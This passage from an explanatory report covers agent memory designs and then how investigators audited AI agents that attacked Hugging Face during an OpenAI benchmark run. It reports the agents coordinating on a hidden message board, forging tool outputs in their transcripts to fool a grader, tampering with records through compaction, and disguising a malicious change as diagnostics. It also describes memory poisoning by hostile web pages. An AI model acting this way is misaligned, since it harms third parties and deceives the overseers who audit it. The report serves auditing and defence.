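The 1.5-point gain is weak evidence that the links help. It amounts to about 23 questions, and the two versions routed 234 questions differently even though the links don't change what the router reads. Among the questions both versions escalated, only the linked version was right on 31 and only the unlinked version was right on 25, a difference that chance could easily produce. The log helped much more than the links, since even the unlinked version scored 8.1 points above entries alone.

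Links have another use that accuracy scores don't measure. A person who doubts an answer can open the page behind it.

### Questions the router gets wrong

The router caught 71.7 per cent of the questions that the log could answer and the entries couldn't. It let the agent answer the rest from inadequate entries, with no warning to the user. Zhu and colleagues sorted 61 of these misses by cause. In 26 cases the entries lacked a required detail, such as a name. In 17 the router failed to tell similar people or events apart, and in 16 it didn't detect that the question called for an exact answer.

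Of 378 questions that the version with only entries got wrong, the largest group, 41.3 per cent, failed because the retrieved entries didn't contain the answer. In another 28.8 per cent, the model had replaced a specific answer with a general description, such as "her home country" for Sweden. The second kind of loss should be easier to repair, because the vague entry still leads to the right page.

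The researchers trained the router on questions they had answered both from the entries and from the log. The correct choice was to use the entries if they explicitly contained the answer, and to escalate if only the log produced it. The researchers discarded questions that neither could answer. The router, a small model, first learned to imitate GPT-5's decisions on these questions. It was then trained with a scoring rule that gave 1 point for a correct result and deducted 1.5 for a wrong one. The rule also deducted 0.1 for escalating, and a further 0.4 if the entries would have been enough.

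After training, the router escalated 71.7 per cent of the questions that needed the log, up from 44.7 per cent. Of the 601 questions it sent to the log, the agent could have answered 339 correctly from the entries. An unnecessary escalation takes a few seconds and some tokens, but a missed allergy could put someone in hospital, so an assistant that handles medical questions should have a router that escalates even more readily.

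### Letting questions decide what to keep

Write-back uses the questions actually asked to correct the writer's first guess about what would matter. To test it, Zhu and colleagues ran the same 1,540 questions three times and updated the entries between runs. With new findings merged into related entries, the number of questions routed to the entries alone rose from 932 to 1,224. Average tokens per question fell from 3,958 to 2,447, and accuracy stayed at about 85 per cent.

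This is close to the best case for write-back, because the test repeated every question word for word. Real users seldom repeat a question exactly, so the savings would be smaller. Three rounds are also too few to show whether the entries would stay intact through hundreds of edits, which is where the rewritten lessons in the puzzle experiments failed. TierMem has some protection, since a program can rebuild a damaged entry from its linked pages.

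### Lossless Context Management

TierMem answers questions about finished conversations. In *LCM*, Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) apply the same idea to an ongoing session and call their design Lossless Context Management. Their company, Voltropy, built it into Volt, a coding agent derived from OpenCode.

The program saves every user message, model response and tool result verbatim in a database called the immutable store. On each call, the model reads recent messages in full and summaries of older ones. When the context passes a soft limit, a model summarizes older messages in the background while the agent keeps working, and the program swaps in the summary between turns. If the context reaches a hard limit first, the agent has to wait for the summary. Below the soft limit, the program only records messages, so short tasks have no extra overhead.

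As summaries pile up, the model condenses several of them into a higher-level summary. This produces a graph with verbatim messages at the bottom, their summaries above them, and summaries of summaries above those. The program puts the identifiers of the underlying content next to each summary, regardless of what the model wrote. The agent can therefore trace each summary to the messages it replaced, whereas in MemGPT the model has to search for old messages.

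Suppose a summary contains only the words "tried several fixes", and the agent needs to find out which ones failed. It can search the whole history for a text pattern and get the matches grouped by the summary that covers them. It can also have the summary expanded into the original messages. The main agent is not allowed to do this itself, because the expanded text could fill its context window again. It must start a sub-agent, a separate model session with its own window, to expand the summary, read the messages and report what it finds.

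Compaction can fail if the model writes a summary longer than the text it is meant to replace. To prevent this, the program first asks for a summary that preserves details. If that isn't shorter, it asks for bullet points at half the target length. If that fails too, it cuts the text to 512 tokens without using a model. This last step shortens any block longer than 512 tokens, so compaction always ends. The cut ignores content, so it can remove a user's rule, though the rule would still be in the store.

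Large files are also an exception to the "lossless" claim. By default, the program records only the location and a short description of any file longer than 25,000 tokens, without copying the file into the store. If the agent later overwrites the file, the record points to the new version instead of the one the agent read.

### Volt against Claude Code

Ehrlich and Blackman compared Volt with Claude Code on part of OOLONG, a benchmark in which the answer depends on almost every line of a long text. For example, the agent might have to count how many of thousands of short questions are about a particular kind of thing. Both agents used Claude Opus 4.6 and could use the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 for small jobs.

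Over inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens, Volt averaged 74.8 and Claude Code 70.3. Claude Code was slightly ahead at 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, and Volt led at every length from 32,000 upwards. Volt's developers ran the comparison, and they excluded tasks in which the model's reasoning showed that it recognized the data. In one such task, the model running in Claude Code reported that it had matched all 3,182 questions against the published labels. Excluding these tasks is reasonable, but it widened Volt's lead, which had been only 74.3 to 72.0.

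We can learn little about Volt's memory from this result. Ehrlich and Blackman attribute the lead to a tool called LLM-Map, which applies one prompt to every item in a file, 16 at a time, checks the form of each answer and retries the failures. The main model never reads the items. The test involves processing a large file, not remembering an earlier part of a session, so the graph of summaries has little to do with the result. They ran no other benchmark, so we don't know how often Volt's agent expands a summary or whether this improves its work.

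### Leaving the text outside the model

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) avoid summaries. Their program stores the text as a variable in a Python session, and the model's context at first contains little more than the text's length and a short opening passage. The model writes code to print parts of the text, search it for words, or cut it into slices and send each slice to another model call. The code stores the answers in variables, and only a short piece of any printed output returns to the main model's context. In the setup in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026), the program truncates this output at about 20,000 characters.

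If the variable held the assistant's eight-week log, the model could start by searching for "allergy" and "peanut". If the search found nothing, the model could cut the log into a hundred slices and have a cheaper model check each one for any food the user can't eat. Nobody would have had to decide in week one that the allergy mattered. But checking every slice means reading the whole log to answer one question. At the rate Zhang and colleagues use for GPT-5-mini, reading its 5.6 million tokens would cost about $1.40.

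The tests used GPT-5 as the main model and GPT-5-mini for the slices. On OOLONG, the recursive version scored 56.0, against 46.0 for an agent that compacted its context and 44.0 for GPT-5 reading the text directly. The recursive version cost $0.43 per task on average, three times as much as the compacting agent. On a harder variant, in which the answer depends on pairs of entries, it scored 58.0 and the other two each scored 0.1.

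Recursion mattered less when a few passages held the answer. On research questions over 1,000 documents (6 to 11 million tokens), the recursive version scored 91.3 and the compacting agent 70.5, but OpenCode, given the documents as a file, scored 94.0. A few passages also hold the answer to the allergy question, so an agent with good ordinary search may not need recursion to answer it.

The method also depends on how well the model programs. With Qwen3-Coder, a second level of recursion lowered the OOLONG score from 48.0 to 26.0, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the model's frequent syntax errors. Even with GPT-5, the cost varied widely between tasks. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) keeps the code and the external text but doesn't require the model to call itself. It focuses on choosing the best of several candidate programs.

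Ehrlich and Blackman compare loops written by a model to the GOTO statement in early programming, which was flexible but easy to get wrong. LLM-Map gives the model a fixed loop instead. They expect the fixed loop's advantage to shrink as models write better code. They didn't test a Recursive Language Model alongside Volt, so their results don't show which approach works better.

### What a summary without links loses

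A summary can combine statements from several parts of a log into one claim that nobody made. *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) gives the example "The user moved to Boston because of the new job". The log may contain both the move and the job without any evidence that one caused the other. If the summary has no links to the log, a reader can't see that it joins two passages, and the agent may use the invented reason in later decisions.

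Liu and Zhao checked 400 entries that two memory systems had written from conversations, comparing each with its cited passages and up to a dozen more from the earlier history. Between 17 and 21 per cent of the entries still lacked support. Having a model check each entry before storing it didn't solve the problem, because the models they tried accepted 59 to 89 per cent of the unsupported entries.

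Rewriting can also record hearsay as fact. In a small set of constructed tests, Kwon (2026, *Manufactured Confidence*) gave memory systems a passing remark that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion to admin. Mem0 and LangMem stored it as a plain fact about her access rights in every test, while a store of verbatim messages never did. Agents that read Mem0's version then approved requests that Alice had no right to make. When Kwon instead wrote in the prompt that Alice was "probably" an admin, two of the five models approved none of these requests, and the other three approved far fewer.

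This can happen without an attacker. In another of Kwon's tests, Alice really had been an admin, but she lost that role in a session the memory system never saw. The stored fact did not show how old it was, and the agent kept approving her requests. When the agent could also consult a reliable staff directory, it made no wrong approvals.

An attacker can exploit the same process. A web page might give a false delivery address for the user. If the summary keeps the address but not the page it came from, the agent will later read it as something it knows about her. Ding and colleagues point out that such an entry can take effect long after the attacker's session has ended, and that filtering the current prompt doesn't help because the false text is already in the agent's memory.

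Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, measured how often a claim loses its source in this way. They wrote 350 pairs of histories. In each pair, the user stated a claim in one history, and in the other the claim came only from another source, such as a tool, an outside document or the assistant. They then had seven models write memories under seven sets of instructions, most adapted from existing memory systems.

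In 48 of the 49 combinations, some claims from other sources entered memory with more authority than their source justified. The remaining combination stored none of those claims. On average, the models stored 26.0 per cent of the claims, and about two thirds of the stored claims had lost the information that limited their use.

The loss affected what agents did. When the stored text didn't name a source, agents acted on the other sources' claims 50.3 per cent of the time and on the user's own claims 49.4 per cent of the time, so they couldn't tell the two apart. Naming the source in the text reduced the rate for other sources' claims only to 40.5 per cent. A separate label stating what the entry could authorize reduced it to 5.8 per cent, and using both reduced it to 2.7 per cent.

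These labels were correct by construction, so Zhan and colleagues also tried producing them automatically. A model identified the message behind each entry, and code set the label according to whether the user, the assistant or a tool had written that message. Forbidden actions fell from 59 in 350 cases to none, and the agents completed as many permitted tasks as before. The method works only if the program can still find the original message. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, calls long-term memory without links to its sources "an opaque evidence source".

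### Links that nobody follows

A link can also miss some of the evidence. Of the entries that Liu and Zhao found unsupported by their own citations, nearly 60 per cent had support elsewhere in the history, so a reader who opened only the cited passages would reject many true entries. TierMem's links instead lead to too much text, because each points to a 1,000-token page rather than a sentence.

A link to the log helps only if a model, a program or a person opens it. Ehrlich and Blackman guarantee that Volt's agent can recover any earlier message, but they don't guarantee that it will do so. In the coding experiments described earlier, saving the full history to a file and mentioning the file in the summary didn't improve results. The instructions in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* have to tell the model not to answer on its first turn without inspecting the text.

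Training may help, though the model still has to recognize that something is missing from its context. In *Verifiable Memory*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep the full history separate from the context and train a model to manage both. Restoring an earlier passage is one of the model's seven possible actions. They report better results than other memory systems on most measures across five benchmarks.

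For actions that are hard to undo, a program can follow the link without a request from the model. Before the agent sends a payment, for example, code could open the log passage that the stored account number came from and block the payment unless the user wrote that passage.

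## Investigating agents after the fact: the Hugging Face breach and the records auditors need

A program can read the log before an agent makes a payment, but after something goes wrong, people have to read it themselves to find out what the agent did and why. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can attack a piece of software through a particular flaw. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a place to leave messages for one another, and about 700 joined the attack.

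OpenAI let outsiders examine its records. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at the company. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own technical report.

### What the investigators had

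One of the two main sources was a copy of the message board. It had about 1.2 million entries, but most were pieces of files that the agents had split up to fit into a single entry each. METR counted about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. The other source was about 1,300 transcripts. Each contained one agent's actions and its raw chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it acts. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens.

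The investigators needed three visits to get a nearly complete set of transcripts. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether any were missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace them to the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could match only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI later traced six with a more thorough search. It then ran a simpler, broader search for agents that had used the board, which returned 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set.

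In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and the probable author of six more. Since only one message was unexplained, agents outside the set of transcripts probably wrote no more than about 5 per cent of the messages. This check needed the board's messages as well as the transcripts, because a missing transcript can't be detected from the other transcripts alone, but a message with no author among them shows that one is missing.

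### How three people got through it

If the transcripts averaged a million tokens each, which is probably an underestimate, they would total nearly a billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than thirty years to read them. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which used roughly $400,000 of free credits.

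The investigators used simple text patterns to sort the board's entries into pieces of files, questions, results and so on. For the transcripts, they described a behaviour, such as trying to deceive humans, and had the model go through every context window and list the entries that showed it. The model explained each entry and rated its importance from 1 to 5. METR ran twelve such searches over the full set. Other agents read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, and wrote up their conclusions in well over a thousand pages. The three people checked as many excerpts as they could by hand.

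The agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered warning a human returned ten hits, of which only three to six were real. The investigators also couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them deliberately, since about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model.

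An early search for deception missed that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. When the investigators found examples, they wrote a new search and ran it over all the transcripts. They could do this because OpenAI had kept them. Summaries written to answer the earlier question might have left out the evidence the investigators needed.

### Gaps and forgeries

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but not the time of each action. The investigators estimated the missing times by interpolating between points where an agent encountered the current time, for example by running a command that prints the date. They tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them from the known times around them. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours.

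Some activity was missing from the transcripts altogether. An agent's container, the isolated environment it worked in, occasionally reset to an earlier state. Each reset erased the latest part of the transcript and returned the agent's memory to an earlier point, but its messages stayed on the board. METR estimates that resets erased the record of 3 to 4 per cent of what the agents did after finding the board. Other transcripts ended too early. In three cases, a message appeared on the board between half an hour and three and a half hours after its author's transcript ended.

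The agents mistakenly believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had cheated, so they looked for ways to make cheating look like honest work. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, in which an agent had forged a tool call to look like something other than what had run. In one, the agent appears to run a command that prints the word REAL, but the recorded output is SPOOFTEST. Every forgery the investigators found was a small, obvious test. A thorough forgery might leave no trace, but the investigators think they would have seen intermediate cases if agents had gone that far.

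OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. METR found altered output in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both can be true if the graders and monitors read a different record, but OpenAI doesn't specify which logs it means.

The copy of the board may also have been altered. OpenAI made it on 20 July, and by 19 July agents had gained administrator access that would probably have let them edit or delete messages. METR considers it unlikely that they did so. METR couldn't establish whether any agent had managed to edit its own transcript, or why many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Its investigators also had no access to the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents involved, so they couldn't test explanations by running that model again.

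### Three questions, three records

An auditor needs one record to show what happened, another to show what was in the agent's context when it acted, and a third to show where its beliefs came from.

| Question | Record that answers it | What METR had |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The raw log, checked against records kept elsewhere | Transcripts and the message board |
| What did the agent have in view? | The exact text sent to the model, including any compaction summary | Chains of thought; the report doesn't mention compaction summaries |
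| Where did a belief come from? | Provenance links | No ready-made links; it matched messages with the agents that wrote and read them |

Investigators can best answer the first question from the raw log when someone else has kept a log too. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in, and its investigation had turned up the name of one of OpenAI's servers. Because the two sets of records matched, neither company had to trust the other's agents or logs.

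A complete log of events can still mislead an auditor about what the agent knew. After a reset, one agent saw messages it had written and reasoned that it did not remember sending them. The board shows that the agent sent them, so an auditor relying on it could wrongly assume that the agent still remembered doing so.

To reconstruct what an agent saw, auditors need a record of what the program put into each call. The program can store the log once, along with each summary and the position where it replaced older messages, instead of saving every prompt in full. In the earlier example of a coding session with 200 calls, the full prompts total 11.1 million tokens even with compaction, while the log is 400,000 tokens and three summaries of 4,000 tokens add 3 per cent to it. The program must also record any old output it masked and any search results or reminders it inserted.

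METR doesn't explain what the agents carried over from one context window to the next. Its searches went through the transcripts window by window, so there were presumably many such transitions. OpenAI mentions that models sometimes abused context compaction while trying to erase or tamper with their records, so at least some of them could compact. An auditor can check what each agent still knew at any point if the transcripts include the summaries from compaction, but otherwise has to guess.

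The mistaken belief about the grader shows why the origin of a belief matters. Agents had picked it up from the academic paper about ExploitGym. One of them passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and told it that the grader was strict about how an agent reached the answer. The newer agent then directed hundreds of others, and much of their work was meant to fool that grader. According to METR, OpenAI had never set up such a grader, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting answers they had already worked out.

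The newer agent also reasoned, in METR's paraphrase, that it didn't need to inspect a piece of source code because its predecessor had already done so. An auditor who reads only the newer agent's transcript finds a claim and the name of the agent that made it, but any evidence for the claim is in another transcript.

The investigators had to reconstruct these connections afterwards. GPT-5.6 Sol picked out the five most important messages written and the ten most important messages read in each context window, and a program matched the written messages with the read ones. This produced about 110,000 seemingly different messages, more than the agents had posted, partly because it counted failed attempts to post. If a program records the link when the text is written, as TierMem and Volt do for their summaries, nobody has to infer it from the wording later.

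### What an agent's own summary proves

A summary written by the audited agent is poor evidence of what happened, because the agent may omit or soften details or describe its own wrongdoing as harmless. During the attack, one agent proposed a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and labelled it as temporary network diagnostics. The GPT-5.6 Sol analysis agent that summarized this transcript didn't make clear that the change was malicious and the label deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to recheck, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change. METR considers the first summary substantially misleading, and noticed the problem only because someone could compare the summary with the transcript.

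Compaction summaries are good evidence of what an agent was working from. In the simulated version of Summer Yue's inbox, one summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, with no mention of waiting for approval. It misstated the user's request, but it is what the agent read before deleting ten emails. An auditor with only the log would conclude that the agent had ignored an instruction in front of it, while one with only the summary would conclude that the user had never given the instruction. With both, the auditor can see that compaction dropped the instruction and can recommend pinning it, which would help less if the agent had disobeyed.

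A summary can therefore serve as evidence if the program saves it unchanged, along with the time it went into use. A system that overwrites its old summaries destroys this evidence at every update. If a system has rewritten a user's profile every Sunday for a year, an auditor explaining a decision made in March needs the version that was in use then.

### Compaction that nobody can read

An auditor may not be able to read the summary. Developers who use OpenAI's models can have OpenAI's servers compact a long conversation. According to OpenAI's documentation from early 2026, the server returns an encrypted item, which the developer sends back with the next call so that the model can continue. The documentation describes this item as opaque and not meant for people to interpret. Anthropic's server-side compaction, introduced around the same time, returns the summary as ordinary text.

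The encrypted item may help the model continue as well as a written summary would, or better. But a developer who saves it can show only that the agent had some compressed version of its past, not whether that version included a particular rule. Asking the model to describe the contents produces another model-written text, which may leave things out. A developer who expects audits can save the full conversation before each compaction and have the model write a plain-text summary instead of an encrypted item. Pinning also helps, because a rule that the program repeats outside the encrypted item is visible in the saved prompt.

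### A log that reveals changes

Even a complete log is weak evidence if its owner could have edited it. METR relied on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted, and noticed no sign of redaction. A hash chain, which many signed ledgers use, allows a stronger check.

The fingerprints come from a hash function. With a good one, such as SHA-256, a tiny change to the text gives an unrelated fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. The fingerprint of each entry also covers the one before it:

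h(i) = H(h(i − 1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function and h(i) is the fingerprint stored with entry *i*. A toy version, simple enough to compute by hand, multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the number of letters in the new entry, and keeps the last three digits. The starting fingerprint is 0. In the three-entry log below, someone later changes the first entry from "User: wait for my approval" to "User: go ahead".

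| Entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. User: wait for my approval / User: go ahead | 21 | 11 |
| 2. Agent: list emails | 162 | 92 |
| 3. Agent: delete ten emails | 154 | 664 |

Entries 2 and 3 are unchanged, but their fingerprints no longer match the stored ones. The toy function is useless for security, since any first entry with 21 letters would pass. With SHA-256, the forger would have to find a different text with the same 256-bit fingerprint.

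A forger who controls the whole log can recalculate the fingerprints after the change, and the resulting chain 11, 92, 664 is internally consistent. Storing the latest fingerprint somewhere the forger can't reach makes the change detectable. If the program had sent 154 to an outside auditor when the agent finished, the auditor would see that the log now ends in 664. The stored fingerprint would also expose the removal of the last entry, which otherwise leaves a shorter but valid chain.

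### What an unbroken chain doesn't prove

The chain shows that nobody has altered the entries since the program added them and sent out the fingerprint, but not that the entries were true or complete. The forged output SPOOFTEST was already false when it entered the transcript, so a hash chain would have preserved it. Actions that a reset erased before the program logged them, or that took place on a system with no log, leave no break in the chain.

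Both problems are smaller when the record comes from a system outside the agent's control. For an email assistant, the mail server's list of deletions is better evidence than the output the agent received. The program that writes the log should also run where the agent can't change it.

Anyone could post on the message board under any name, and on 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began to sign their messages with cryptographic keys. METR found 19 agents that had published keys and 429 signed messages. A signature proves that the holder of a key wrote the message, but only an agent's own announcement linked a key to that agent. At least one agent acted on a signed message, apparently without checking the signature.

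### Merkle logs and derivation graphs

To check one entry in a hash chain, an auditor has to recalculate the chain up to the next trusted fingerprint, which may be many entries later. A Merkle log arranges the fingerprints in a tree instead. The program hashes the entries' fingerprints in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one fingerprint, the root, remains. To prove that an entry belongs to the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring fingerprints, one at each level, and the auditor uses them to recalculate the root. For a log the size of the message board, with 1.2 million entries, that takes 21 fingerprints, or 672 bytes. The auditor doesn't need to see the other entries, which may contain private information. The operator can also prove with a few fingerprints that today's log is yesterday's log with entries added at the end.

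MemLineage, a design for agent memory, combines a Merkle log with a derivation graph, whose arrows connect each stored item to the items it came from. An auditor can follow the arrows backwards to find the origin of a belief, or forwards from a false web page to find every memory that might depend on it. If the Merkle log covers the arrows too, an operator can't later replace "from a web page" with "from the user" without changing the log's root.

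The graph has limits that fingerprints don't remove. When a model writes a summary from twenty messages, the program can record which messages were in the prompt but not which of them influenced a given sentence. If it draws arrows to all twenty, the auditor has more to read. If a model selects the sources instead, it may pick the wrong ones. A correct arrow can also lead to a source that the summary misrepresents.

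### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring and those that serve as safety components in certain regulated products. Under Article 12, these systems must be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The records must help identify situations in which a system may present a risk, and support monitoring after it goes into use. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use the system. Other laws can change the period, including data protection law, which may require erasure.

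These duties have not started. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force in July 2026 and postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act classifies by use, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

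The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. For other systems, Article 12 doesn't mention compaction summaries, provenance links or protection against tampering. A developer could record every tool call and still be unable to show what the agent was reading when it made one. Keeping logs for six months may also not be enough for an agent with a long memory. If a mistake entered a user's profile eleven months ago, the link to its source may point to a log entry that the provider has deleted.

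An ordinary email assistant probably falls outside these rules, because sorting an inbox isn't normally a high-risk use. OpenAI's evaluation probably would have too, since the Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market. METR has asked companies to go further voluntarily. The Decoder reported in July that METR wants them to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers.

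### If nobody can read the log

One objection to relying on raw logs is that they can be too long for people to read. Three people could not read a billion words, so they relied on summaries written by a model, and those summaries had the same faults as an agent's memory. METR gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 verbatim excerpts from chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed it to publish only 30, so some of the evidence is available to the public only as a paraphrase.

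The investigators still had the full log as well as their summaries, so they could go back to a transcript when a summary looked wrong, run a new search when a new question came up, and estimate how much they had missed by checking a random sample of 100 of the 70,000 messages. An agent can't do any of this once its old messages are gone.

Random sampling can reveal common behaviour but often misses rare behaviour. A random sample of 100 transcripts from 1,300 would include any particular transcript only about 8 per cent of the time. To find rare events, the investigators depended on the model's searches, and METR acknowledges that these could have missed stronger cases of deception if there were only a few.

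METR didn't measure how well people would have done with the logs compared with the summaries. It believes a reasonable researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors, but that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in six days without the agents. Researchers could usefully test this by planting known events in a set of transcripts, giving some reviewers the logs with a search tool and others only summaries, and counting what each group found in the same number of hours.

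The reviewing model also has to be able to process the logs. Safety filters may block them because they contain details of the attack. The Record reports that Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model on its own machines after usage restrictions blocked its forensic work. METR ran into the same kind of filter until OpenAI gave it access to GPT-5.6 Sol without one.

Someone also has to decide what a finding means. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network activity. According to OpenAI, the responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
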